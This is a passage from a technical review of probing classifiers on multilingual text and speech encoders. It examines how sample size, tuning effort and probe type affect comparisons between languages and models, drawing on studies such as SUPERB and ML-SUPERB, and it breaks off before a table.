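If Acs and colleagues had tuned the probe separately for each task, they would have had only 200 development sentences on which to compare settings. For a probe with true accuracy p and n sentences, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 200, the standard error is 0.021, or 2.1 points. A probe that is right 90% of the time in the long run will therefore usually score between 86% and 94%. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the randomness from training but not the randomness from the choice of test sentences, because every run uses the same 200.

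Comparing two probes on the same sentences is more precise, because a sentence that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and only sentences on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that in the long run probe A is right and probe B wrong on 3.5% of sentences, and the reverse is true on 2.5%, so A is better by one percentage point. In a sample of 200 sentences, the expected counts are seven and five, and the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 1.7 points. A researcher who keeps the higher-scoring probe and breaks ties at random will choose the worse one about 28% of the time.

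Searching a larger grid makes the problem worse. If 36 equally good settings disagreed with one another at the same rate, the highest validation score would typically be about 2.5 points above their average through luck alone. A researcher might report that Russian needs 100 hidden units and Turkish needs 50, when the difference arose by chance. With so little data, tuning for each task can make comparisons between languages less reliable than using a reasonable fixed setting for all of them.

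Choosing one setting by its average over all 247 development sets would make better use of the same data. Together the sets contain about 49,400 sentences, so the standard error of the difference between two probes would fall to about 0.11 points. However, the chosen setting would suit the languages with the most tasks, which are largely Slavic. Giving each language equal weight would avoid that but make the average noisier.

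The same calculation can be applied to a breakdown by language. With one run of each probe and the same rate of disagreement, the effect of changing the probe would have a standard error of about 0.5 points over the 13 Russian tasks and 0.9 points over the four Turkish ones. The standard error of the change in the gap between the two languages would be about one point. The breakdown would therefore reveal a four-point shift, as in the invented example, but would usually miss a one-point shift.

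### Sample sizes for a reliable comparison

Zhu and colleagues measure reliability by statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and aim for at least 0.8. They use McNemar's test, which compares two probes based on the sentences that only one of them gets right.

The table gives the approximate numbers of test sentences needed for a power of 0.8 at the 5% significance level. These numbers are based on accuracies near 90% and, for the two probes, disagreement on 6% of sentences. The last column is for one task in two languages, where the test sentences are necessarily different.

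| True difference | Two probes, same sentences | Two languages, sentences in each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 190 | 570 |
| 3 points | 520 | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 14,000 |
| 0.25 points | 75,000 | 230,000 |

Two hundred test sentences are therefore enough to detect a difference of about five points between two probes on a single task, but not the differences of one or two points that often decide a ranking. Comparing two languages requires about three times as many sentences in each language, because McNemar's test needs both sets of predictions to cover the same examples and so does not apply. Zhu and colleagues leave comparisons between tasks as an open problem.

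Their own experiments required somewhat more data than the table suggests. Logistic regression and a small MLP differed by about three points on sentence length, and detecting that difference reliably took more than 768 test sentences, though 3,072 were enough. The task has six labels and is harder than most tasks in the 42-language study, so the two probes probably disagreed on more than 6% of sentences.

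Zhu and colleagues offer a formula for planning a dataset from a pilot study. It takes half the accuracy difference observed between the two probes and gives the number of training examples that would keep each probe's accuracy within that distance of the best achievable one. The estimates are very conservative. For the sentence-length comparison, a pilot with 3,072 test sentences leads to a recommendation of about 115,000 training sentences, although 12,288 were enough in practice. Few treebanks have as many sentences as the formula recommends, but researchers can at least use the pilot study to see when they have too little data to tell two settings apart.

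### Other wide studies

LINSPECTOR, a collection of probing tasks by Şahin and colleagues, covers 15 tasks and 24 languages. It uses lists of word forms rather than sentences, includes only frequent words, and leaves out forms with more than one analysis. Acs and colleagues deliberately included rare and ambiguous words, so their probe sometimes has to rely on information the encoder took from the context. A fixed probe that suits one collection may not suit the other.

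*Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) uses LINSPECTOR and plots accuracy separately for each language and layer. A similar plot with a line for each probe would show whether changing the settings raises accuracy for some languages and lowers it for others.

Broad studies often use linear probes. *Holmes*, a benchmark that accompanies a review of over 270 probing studies, trains linear probes on frozen language models and checks them with control tasks and an information-theoretic measure. In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) used a fixed linear probe to study what XLM-RoBERTa learns at different stages of training. They trained their own copy of the model and saved it at 39 points. They trained the probe, a single linear layer, using a learning rate of 0.001, batches of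 256, early stopping and at most 50 passes through the data. They averaged the results over five runs.

The study's probes cover 44 languages for part-of-speech tagging and two tasks on grammatical dependencies, and 15 for natural language inference. The study covers up to 94 languages only when it measures how well the model predicts text, which needs no probe.

Unlike Acs and colleagues, Blevins and colleagues used different amounts of probing data for different languages. They found that languages with more data tended to score higher on most tasks, so the scores partly reflect treebank size. They acknowledge that this limits comparisons between languages and focus on how each language's scores change during training.

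Their choice of layer mattered more. They first probed only the final layer, and scores in many languages fell late in training, as if the model were losing what it had learned. When they probed the other layers for a few languages, scores from lower layers were often still rising. The best internal layer scored an average of 7.6 points higher than the final one at labelling grammatical relations in Czech, English, Hindi and Japanese. Much of the information had apparently moved to lower layers, where a probe on the final layer could not detect it.

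## When the type of probe changes the answer: question types, learner proficiency and sparse features

Acs and colleagues found that changing the probe hardly affected the average result over 247 tasks, but their five probes were similar to one another. Studies of newer models have compared classifiers that differ more, and sometimes the choice of classifier determines which language or model scores higher.

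### Question types in seven languages

In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, Kokot and Poelman (2025) test whether a multilingual encoder distinguishes yes/no questions ("Is it raining?") from content questions ("Who left?"). They use 8,620 questions in seven languages and the encoder Glot500, a 12-layer transformer that covers 511 languages. For each question, they average the token vectors into one vector of 768 numbers.

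Their probe is a two-layer MLP with 384 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.001. They use these settings for every language, but for each language they report the Glot500 layer with the highest accuracy. They compare the probe with logistic regression and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Both classifiers take TF-IDF features instead of Glot500's vectors. These features record how often each word piece occurs in a question and give more weight to pieces that are rare elsewhere.

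Each cell gives accuracy in %, then selectivity. Kokot and Poelman divide selectivity by control accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the figures in earlier sections. The last column gives the accuracy of a fine-tuned Glot500.

| Language | Logistic regression, TF-IDF | XGBoost, TF-IDF | MLP, Glot500 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 90.9 / 0.92 | 97.4 / 0.83 | 85.7 / 0.20 | 74.1 |
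| English | 83.6 / 0.55 | 80.9 / 0.56 | 97.3 / 0.95 | 91.8 |
| Finnish | 84.5 / 0.85 | 87.2 / 0.91 | 94.5 / 0.89 | 92.3 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 / 0.41 | 65.5 / 0.23 | 80.9 / 0.62 | 73.6 |
| Japanese | 64.1 / 0.25 | 64.1 / 0.28 | 82.6 / 1.07 | 88.0 |
| Korean | 66.3 / 0.43 | 73.6 / 0.48 | 76.4 / 0.53 | 91.1 |
| Russian | 86.4 / 0.85 | 77.2 / 0.50 | 97.3 / 0.95 | 96.4 |

The probe beats both TF-IDF classifiers in every language except Arabic, though its lead in Korean is only about four test questions. Kokot and Poelman write that their set-up ensures differences reflect the representations and not the capacity of the probe. But no classifier received both kinds of input, so the table cannot separate the effect of the features from the effect of the classifier.

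The TF-IDF columns show how much the classifier alone can change a comparison between languages. With logistic regression, Arabic leads Russian by 4.5 points, but with XGBoost on the same features it leads by 20.2. Indonesian is 1.0 point ahead of Korean with logistic regression and 8.1 points behind with XGBoost.

Much of the Arabic probe's low selectivity comes from its unbalanced test set. Always guessing the more common label scores 71.4% on the Arabic test questions and 50.0% in the other languages, although the full Arabic dataset is almost balanced. The Arabic probe's control accuracy (its accuracy with shuffled labels) is also 71.4%, presumably because it gives every question the same label. With that control accuracy, even a perfect probe would have a selectivity of only (100 − 71.4)/71.4 = 0.40. XGBoost's control accuracy in Arabic was 53.2%, which allows a selectivity of up to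 0.88. If the Arabic probe's control accuracy had been 50%, its selectivity would have been 0.71 instead of 0.20. The Japanese probe's selectivity is high partly because its control accuracy happened to be only 39.8%. At 50%, its selectivity would fall from 1.07 to 0.65.

To explain the 11.7-point gap in accuracy between XGBoost and the Arabic probe, Kokot and Poelman point to the Arabic particle *hal*, which marks yes/no questions unambiguously. The particle has its own column among the TF-IDF features, but the Glot500 vector averages it with the rest of the question, which may have made it harder for the probe to detect. The probe's settings may also be poorly suited to Arabic. The fine-tuned model's even lower accuracy doesn't rule this out, because that model has the same kind of classifier on top, and fewer than 800 training questions may be too few to adjust a whole encoder.

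Running XGBoost and logistic regression on the Glot500 vectors would help settle this. If XGBoost reached 97% on them, the MLP would explain the lower score. If all three classifiers stayed near 86%, the averaged vectors would be the more likely cause. Without that experiment, the Arabic result is weak evidence that Glot500 itself represents Arabic questions poorly.

Kokot and Poelman also predict numerical properties, such as the depth of a question's grammatical tree, and the best method again depends on the language. For tree depth, the probe has the lowest error in Finnish, Korean and Russian, a linear model on TF-IDF features in English, and XGBoost in Japanese. The paper's summary table doesn't show this because it reports each method only in its best language, and so compares a linear model for English with a probe for Korean.

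### Learner proficiency and a lead of 0.002

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) ask whether encoders represent how well someone writes in a foreign language. They use 6,049 learner texts from nine corpora in seven languages, labelled from A1 (beginner) to a combined C level. They probe every fifth layer of seven encoders with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters.

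Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan train five probes, without tuning any of them and mostly with the software's default settings. Linear regression predicts the level as a number. Ordinal regression does too, but also learns where on its scale each level begins. Logistic regression treats the levels as separate classes. The other two probes are MLPs, one predicting a number and the other a class.

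They score agreement with the true levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. These are the scores for two sizes of the same encoder, Qwen3, averaged over layers:

| Probe | 4B | 8B | 8B minus 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.630 | 0.531 | −0.099 |
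| Ordinal regression | 0.665 | 0.647 | −0.018 |
| MLP predicting a number | 0.675 | 0.658 | −0.017 |
| Logistic regression | 0.659 | 0.683 | +0.024 |
| MLP predicting a class | 0.674 | 0.694 | +0.020 |
| Average of all five | 0.661 | 0.643 | −0.018 |
| Average without linear regression | 0.668 | 0.670 | +0.002 |

The 4B model seems better than the 8B model across all five probes. Without linear regression, the 8B model leads by 0.002, which is too little to support a ranking. Of the remaining four probes, two favour the 4B model and two favour the 8B model, each by about 0.02. Leaving out both linear and logistic regression would put the 4B model ahead by 0.005, while leaving out both linear and ordinal regression would put the 8B model ahead by 0.009. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan found a significant difference between the two models at only one of the layers they tested. If each probe's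 best layer is used instead of its average over layers, the 8B model leads by 0.007 even with linear regression included.

Linear regression probably does badly on the 8B model because of its penalty, which has a strength of 1 for every encoder. The vectors have 2,560 numbers in the 4B model and 4,096 in the 8B model, and there are only about 4,840 training texts. For regression without a penalty on normally distributed inputs, fitting the noise in n training examples with p inputs adds an expected error of about

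σ² × p/(n − p − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The multiplier is 0.3 for a vector of 1,024 numbers, 1.1 for 2,560 and 5.5 for 4,096. A penalty reduces this error by an amount that depends on the scale of the vectors, so the figures only indicate why longer vectors need more restraint.

The results on corpora left out of training fit this explanation well. Linear regression is the best of the five probes for all three encoders with vectors of at most 1,024 numbers, and the worst for all four encoders with longer vectors. Choosing the penalty separately for each encoder might remove most of the 8B model's deficit.

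The same untuned settings produce a much larger reversal between two other models. With linear regression, the smallest encoder, Google's 0.3B Gemma, averages 0.610 and Qwen3-8B averages 0.531. With the MLP that predicts a number, Gemma drops to 0.175 and Qwen3-8B rises to 0.658. A linear probe can read proficiency from Gemma's vectors, so the MLP's low score is more likely due to failed training than to missing information.

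The linear probes' scores decline in the later layers of Qwen3-4B, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the model's representation of proficiency changes from linear to non-linear around layer 25. A fixed penalty could also cause some of this decline if the scale of the vectors changes from layer to layer.

Their main finding does not depend on any of this. When they left each corpus out of training in turn and tested on it, mean agreement fell from 0.587 to 0.379, or about 35%. (The paper gives the fall as 37.9%, and the entries in its results table average about 0.36, not 0.379.) Layer-averaged scores fell for every encoder and every type of probe. This is partly because the new test is harder. An XGBoost baseline that uses only the lengths of texts, sentences and words also dropped, from 0.446 to 0.336. But the probes' average lead over that baseline shrank from 0.141 to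 0.043, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had mostly learned features of particular corpora, such as their topics and languages. The fall in mean agreement is about a hundred times the gap between the two Qwen models. When linear regression is excluded, the 4B model again leads on the unseen corpora, by 0.006.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to convert a model's vectors into much longer vectors in which nearly every number is zero. Researchers hope that each number in the longer vectors, called a latent, corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of living rooms.

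In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents beat probes trained on the original vectors. They used 113 datasets with two labels each, on questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a headline appeared on the front page. The main experiments used the vector of the last token at layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B.

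They trained five types of probe on the original vectors: logistic regression, logistic regression on the vectors' principal components (their main directions of variation), nearest neighbours, XGBoost and an MLP. They tried ten settings of each type and kept the one with the highest AUROC on validation data. With more than 128 training examples, they set aside 20% for validation, and with fewer they mostly used cross-validation. For each dataset, they then chose the type with the highest validation score and used only its test score.

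Each sparse probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two labels. The researchers used three autoencoders of different sizes, which gave six sparse probes. They added these to the five ordinary types and checked whether choosing from all eleven improved the test score. A sparse probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding sparse probes also did not improve the average score when training examples were scarce, one label was rare or some labels were wrong.

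Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues had reported a small advantage for sparse probes on a single dataset. Their sparse probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which sparse probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes in that comparison still received only the last token. To let them use the whole text, Kantamneni and colleagues added a probe that scores a text as

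Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), with aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

where xₜ is the vector of token t. The probe learns q, which determines how much weight each token receives, and v, which separates the two labels. With this baseline included, the sparse probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although the paper mentions 60 datasets, so each probably represents only a handful of cases. Even so, more than half of the wins gained a fairer explanation once both sides could use the whole text.

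Sparse probes can mislead comparisons between languages. In one case, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, its AUROC was only 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase. A researcher who probed only that latent might conclude that the model represents the concept much better in English, without realizing that restricting the probe to one latent had excluded the French information.

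### Equal tuning effort

Kantamneni and colleagues call for equal effort in optimising baselines. Without it, one of two equally good methods can appear better. Suppose that the AUROC of each method varies from setting to setting around an average of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten settings will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.83. A researcher who tries ten settings of a new method and one of the old will therefore expect to find a false improvement of 0.03, provided that the validation data reliably identify the best setting. With noisier data the false improvement is smaller, but it still favours the method with more trials. Unequal tuning shortfalls therefore distort comparisons between methods just as they do between languages.

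Although each method gets the same number of trials, logistic regression is tuned more thoroughly than the MLP. Logistic regression has one penalty to tune, and ten values cover its range fairly well. The MLP has 225 possible combinations of settings (three depths, three widths, five learning rates and five penalty strengths), and ten trials sample about 4% of them. This difference may partly explain why Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression most often had the best test score among the ordinary probes. It does not weaken their conclusion about sparse probes, because a better search for the MLP could only have made the baselines stronger.

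They chose layer 20 because the ordinary probes did best there, which may have put the sparse probes at a disadvantage. But they also used average test scores to decide which autoencoders and how many latents to use, which slightly favoured the sparse probes.

Picking a latent also means searching through tens of thousands of them, and some will match a concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that probes on a single latent reach comparable accuracy whether the autoencoder is fully trained or its main parts stay random throughout training. A random autoencoder of the same size is therefore a useful baseline, because it gives the researcher just as many latents to search.

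Other work has found an advantage for sparse features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that these results need not contradict those of Kantamneni and colleagues, because the studies differ in their classifiers, selected latents, baselines and methods of combining tokens. Nobody has determined which of these differences explains the disagreement.

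Unequal tuning can also change a comparison between languages. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained probes to detect wrong answers from a language model's vectors in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The table gives AUROC for the vector just before the answer begins:

| Model | English: linear | English: MLP | Hinglish: linear | Hinglish: MLP |
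|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.755 | 0.785 | 0.893 | 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.962 | 0.956 |

On Mistral, detection works better in Hinglish than in English with the linear probe, but worse with the MLP. Singh attributes the MLP's low score to overfitting, which is plausible because fewer than 1% of Mistral's 2,242 Hinglish answers counted as correct. The setup also favored the linear probe. Singh searched all the layers with it, then trained the MLP, with a fixed 64 hidden units, only at the layer where the linear probe had done best. The MLP's drop from English to Hinglish might have been smaller at a layer chosen for the MLP. With vectors from the end of the answer, both probes score higher in Hinglish than in English on all three models.

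### Language identity, where the ranking holds

In some comparisons the type of probe hardly matters. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear and MLP probes to tell which of five languages a sentence is in. They probed every layer of six models and used the same learning rate and number of passes for both probes. These are the average accuracies in %:

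| Model | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| OpenR1-7B | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.5 | 89.9 |

Both probes rank the six models in the same order, and for five of the models their averages differ by at most half a point. Kim and Lee conclude that a linear probe can extract almost all the information about language identity. But the paper's text gives the linear probes' average as 99.8%, which doesn't match the table. GPT-OSS-20B is also a clear exception. On that model, the MLP scores 4.5 points higher than the linear probe on average and 8.5 points higher on Chinese, which reduces English's lead over Chinese from 24.9 points to 19.1. Both probes made at most three passes through the data, so the linear one may not have finished learning on that model.

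Language identity is easy to decode, but limiting the probe's input can still hide it. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes identify a word's language, out of ten, with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model tested. The researchers then gave the probes only the main directions of variation, which account for 98% of the variance. Accuracy fell almost to chance in some middle layers of the Qwen3 models and most of the BLOOM models, but stayed close to the full-vector score in the OPT and XGLM models. Someone who probed only the reduced vectors would wrongly conclude that Qwen3, unlike OPT, loses language information.

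Comparisons with large differences tend to hold when the settings change. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which probes a model for tables of data instead of text, finds that accuracy rises suddenly between layers 8 and 9. The rise stayed between 29 and 32 points when the penalty setting varied from 0.01 to 100.

Small differences are less reliable when the type of probe changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes on medical statements written in four styles. The MLP raised the average AUROC by only 0.023, and its advantage was clear in one of 16 combinations of model and style. Yet clinical notes scored below colloquial language with the linear probe (0.704 versus 0.723) and slightly above it with the MLP (0.743 versus 0.738).

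One remedy is to report results for all the settings that perform about equally well on validation data. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) searches over layers, two types of vector and eleven penalty strengths for a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is right. For each model, 40 combinations had validation errors within 0.005 of the best. The paper gives the worst result among those 40 on each new dataset, so readers can see how much the conclusions depend on which combination the search picked.

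### Probes that measure different things

Tuning cannot make probes agree if they measure different quantities. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) examine whether multilingual models process other languages internally through English. They apply three methods to the same vectors from the middle of a model. The logit lens feeds a vector directly into the model's output layer to see which words score highest. The tuned lens first applies a correction learned for each layer. The third method fits one cluster of vectors to each language and finds which cluster a new vector most resembles.

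On questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English in the later layers than the tuned lens and the clusters did. Those two methods favoured the language of the question. The logit lens and the clusters differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1.

A vector can lie among French vectors and still make an English word the most likely output, so both results can be right. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that "the choice of probe is itself part of the claim". There are no labels for a model's internal language, so a validation set or a larger grid search couldn't show which method is correct.

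## Speech benchmarks: a fixed classifier for every model and what larger ones change

Researchers who probe text models usually choose their own probe, but in speech research a public benchmark prescribes one. *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) set ten tasks in English, fixed a classifier for each, and invited other groups to submit encoders to a leaderboard. *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024) calls it the most widely used benchmark for speech models, so its probes have probably influenced which encoders researchers consider good.

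### What SUPERB fixes and what it lets entrants tune

A speech encoder turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, typically one for every 10 or 20 milliseconds, at each of its layers. SUPERB freezes the encoder and, like Acs and colleagues, gives the probe a weighted sum of all the layers, with weights αₗ learned for each task:

h̃ₜ = Σ αₗ hₜ,ₗ, with αₗ ≥ 0 and Σ αₗ = 1

Here hₜ,ₗ is the vector from layer l at time t.

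Five tasks, including recognising a speaker's emotion and classifying a spoken command, use linear probes. Transcription uses a two-layer bidirectional LSTM with 1,024 units. Speaker verification (deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker) uses an x-vector network, which turns a recording of any length into one vector. Some of these probes are large, though small compared with the encoders. The transcription probe has about 40 million parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as the default probe in the 42-language study.

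SUPERB fixes the type and size of the probe and lets entrants tune only the learning rate. For each combination of encoder and task, they search for the best value between 0.1 and 0.0000001. The search is necessary because encoders favour different learning rates, as Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*.

They defend the design partly on cost. Fine-tuning one large encoder takes four to eight graphics processors, which few university groups could afford for the 15 tasks SUPERB now includes, while the prescribed probes need only one. They also argue that if everyone trains the same probe in the same way, a better score must come from a better encoder.

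SUPERB's own results suggest that this is too simple. The benchmark includes a baseline that gives the probe a spectrogram (the energy at each frequency over time) instead of an encoder's output. In speaker identification, which has a linear probe, the spectrogram scores close to zero and does worse than all 14 encoders. In speaker verification, which uses the same collection of recordings but an x-vector probe, it does better than five of them. The two tasks differ, but the more powerful probe is a likely reason the spectrogram does so much better in verification.

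### Changing the size of the probe

*SUPERB-SG* (Tsai, Chang and colleagues, 2022) added five tasks and tested whether the size of the probe mattered. On three of the tasks, it compared the default probe with probes about half and twice its size, using four encoders and the spectrogram. The rankings hardly changed. With the large probe, two neighbours in the ranking swapped places in speech separation and two in transcription, where the scores were only 0.17 points apart. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the relative performance of encoders does not depend on the probe's architecture.

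That conclusion is too broad, because they mostly changed the probe's size, not its type. Several of the five inputs also had scores that were far apart. In speech translation, for example, the two best encoders scored 14.8 and 15.5 with the default probe and the other inputs scored below 6, so a modest change in settings could not have changed much.

Tsai and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With 5% of the data, the Modified CPC encoder fell from first to fourth place in speech separation. They still call the ranking stable if Modified CPC is left out, but leaving out the encoder that fell makes the test much less informative.

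### Nine encoders and a different type of probe

In *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) tested nine encoders with SUPERB's probes, then with other types of probe from the literature on each task. The encoders were the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, and the much smaller DistilHuBERT. The alternative probes included a Conformer, which combines self-attention with convolution; ContextNet, which is convolutional; and ECAPA-TDNN, a more recent network for recognising speakers.

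The table gives the average score over the nine encoders and the rank correlation between the two probes' results. Parameter counts are for the Base encoders. The transcription scores are word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The speaker verification score is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

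| Task | SUPERB's probe | Alternative probe | Average: SUPERB's | Average: alternative | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read English, errors | LSTM, 39.9M | Conformer, 11.2M | 5.8 | 6.5 | 0.97 |
| Conversational English, errors | LSTM, 39.9M | ContextNet, 32.4M | 34.2 | 32.4 | 0.56 |
| Welsh, errors | LSTM, 40.3M | Two dense layers, 1.9M | 50.6 | 74.5 | 0.62 |
| Basque, errors | LSTM, 40.3M | Two dense layers, 1.9M | 44.7 | 69.5 | 0.15 |
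| Speaker verification, errors | x-vector, 7.0M | ECAPA-TDNN, 9.2M | 5.2 | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| Emotion, accuracy | Linear, under 0.02M | ECAPA-TDNN, 7.3M | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.22 |
| Intent, accuracy | Linear, under 0.02M | LSTM, 42M | 62.1 | 79.0 | 0.66 |

(The paper gives 0.34 for emotion, but the published scores yield 0.22. It seems to have swapped the rank correlation with the ordinary one.)

Only the ranking on read English is reliable, and it also held with a third probe. The recordings come from LibriSpeech, an audiobook collection that is also part of the encoders' training data. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the encoders overfit to it. SUPERB's main transcription task uses the same collection, so its stable ranking may be a poor guide to other kinds of speech.

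Two of the low correlations need some qualification. In Basque, wav2vec 2.0 Large falls from first place to last. The correlation is 0.15 with this encoder included and 0.64 for the other eight, so the low figure mostly reflects how poorly that encoder works with the small dense probe. In conversational English, WavLM Large is fourth with the LSTM and first with ContextNet. Zaiem and colleagues also published scores for a more realistic system, in which a language model aids transcription by favouring likely sequences of words. WavLM Large is then first with both probes, and the rank correlation rises to 0.92.

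### The case for larger probes

In a sequel, *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023), the same group argues that small probes favour large encoders. In intent classification, the Large and Base versions differ by an average of 14.2 points with linear probes but only 3.3 with the LSTM. In emotion recognition, all four Large encoders beat their Base versions with a linear probe, but three of the four lose to them with ECAPA-TDNN. Developers who rely on the benchmark may therefore build larger encoders than they need.

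A better probe can make up for a much smaller encoder, which takes less computation to run. In speaker verification, DistilHuBERT with ECAPA-TDNN as the probe has an error rate of 2.85% and needs about 249 billion multiply-and-add operations for eight recordings. WavLM Large with the x-vector probe has a slightly higher error rate, 2.98%, and needs 881 billion. WavLM Large with ECAPA-TDNN has the lowest error rate of the three, 1.77%.

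Zaiem and colleagues tested whether a larger probe overfits its training data and so does worse on new kinds of recordings. Without further training, the larger probe, ECAPA-TDNN, averaged 49.4% accuracy in emotion recognition on a different set of English recordings by actors, against 46.4% for the linear probe. On recordings in other languages, it averaged 32.2% against 21.0%. Guessing among four emotions would score about 25%, so neither probe transfers well across languages, but the larger one does better. In speaker verification, ECAPA-TDNN also had lower error rates on Chinese speech (17.3% against 19.3%) and Chinese singing (34.5% against 40.7%).

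The evidence has less to do with probe size than the sequel's argument implies. ECAPA-TDNN has only about 30% more parameters than the x-vector probe, so its lower error rate in speaker verification probably comes more from its design than its size. In the transcription tasks, the alternative probes are smaller than SUPERB's. The alternative is much larger only for emotion and intent, where the linear probe also discards the order of the vectors by averaging them over time.

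### Does the larger probe do the work itself?

Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorisation applies here too, since a probe with 42 million parameters can learn a lot by itself. Zaiem and colleagues respond by training the same probes on spectrograms:

| Task | Spectrogram: SUPERB's probe | Spectrogram: alternative | Encoders: SUPERB's probe | Encoders: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification, errors | 9.3 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
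| Emotion, accuracy | 48.5 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 73.0 |
| Intent, accuracy | 12.6 | 42.3 | 62.1 | 79.0 |

The encoders still outperform the spectrogram on average, and Zaiem and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on the quality of the representation. But the table also supports the objection. The alternative probes improve the spectrogram's results more than the encoders', and the encoders' lead in emotion recognition shrinks from 19.2 points to 7.3. In speaker verification, two of the nine encoders do worse than the spectrogram. The larger probes clearly account for more of the performance, so their scores are a poor measure of what an encoder contributes unless the spectrogram's score is also reported.

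Another experiment suggests that most of the larger probe's advantage comes from using encoder layers that the linear probe cannot exploit. In emotion recognition, the linear probe relies almost entirely on high layers, while ECAPA-TDNN often draws on lower ones. Zaiem and colleagues trained ECAPA-TDNN on four encoders with the layer weights fixed at the values that the linear probe had learned. It averaged 68.6%, compared with 67.5% for the linear probe. When it learned its own layer weights, it averaged about 73.4%. This does not fully answer the objection, because the lowest layers are closest to the raw sound, and ECAPA-TDNN may be processing them much as it does a spectrogram.

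Zaiem and colleagues measured, without a probe, whether an encoder gives similar vectors to recordings of the same speaker. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the ranking from ECAPA-TDNN. The method still required them to choose a similarity measure and layer weights, so it did not avoid the problem of settings.

Ideally, a benchmark would report each encoder's lowest error across all probes below a size limit, but nobody can train them all. SUPERB let entrants choose their own probes in some tracks, but those tracks had received no submissions by 2023.

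The SUPERB team largely accepted the criticism. In their 2024 evaluation of 33 encoders, Yang and colleagues say their comparisons hold only "in our specific setting" and advise against ranking encoders with close scores. They say testing several probes would be more thorough but "computationally infeasible". Even one probe per task can require more than 3,000 training runs with 33 encoders, 15 tasks and seven learning rates.

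### From one probe to seven in over 140 languages

*ML-SUPERB* (Shi, Berrebbi and colleagues, 2023) extended SUPERB to 143 languages, with two basic tasks, transcription and language identification. Its probe has two transformer layers and a fixed learning rate of 0.0001, so it is even less adjustable than SUPERB's. In the multilingual tasks, one probe serves all the languages, so they must share its capacity and none can have its own settings.

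Some of the results look like training failures. With about ten minutes of speech from each dataset in each language, the probe on wav2vec 2.0 Large identified the language correctly 30.9% of the time. With an hour, its accuracy was only 8.0%, below the 9.3% from spectrograms. But a probe of the same design that also had to transcribe the speech identified the language correctly 78.2% of the time. The encoder evidently holds the information, so the 8.0% reflects the probe's training more than the encoder. Shi and colleagues also found that several large encoders transcribed worse than their base versions, and suggest that large models generalise less well. An unsuitable learning rate could be part of the reason, and a search over learning rates like SUPERB's would have tested this.

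A year later, in *ML-SUPERB 2.0*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) called the single fixed design "problematic" and varied the probe. They used 142 languages and two multilingual encoders, XLS-R and MMS. They limited trainable parameters to 100 million and tuned only the learning rate, choosing from three values. Besides the original probe, they tried three architectures, each with and without an attention decoder, which produces the transcript one character at a time, taking the earlier characters into account.

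The table gives the character error rate averaged over 122 languages, its standard deviation across languages, and the rate in the worst language. Extra characters count as errors, so a rate can exceed 100%.

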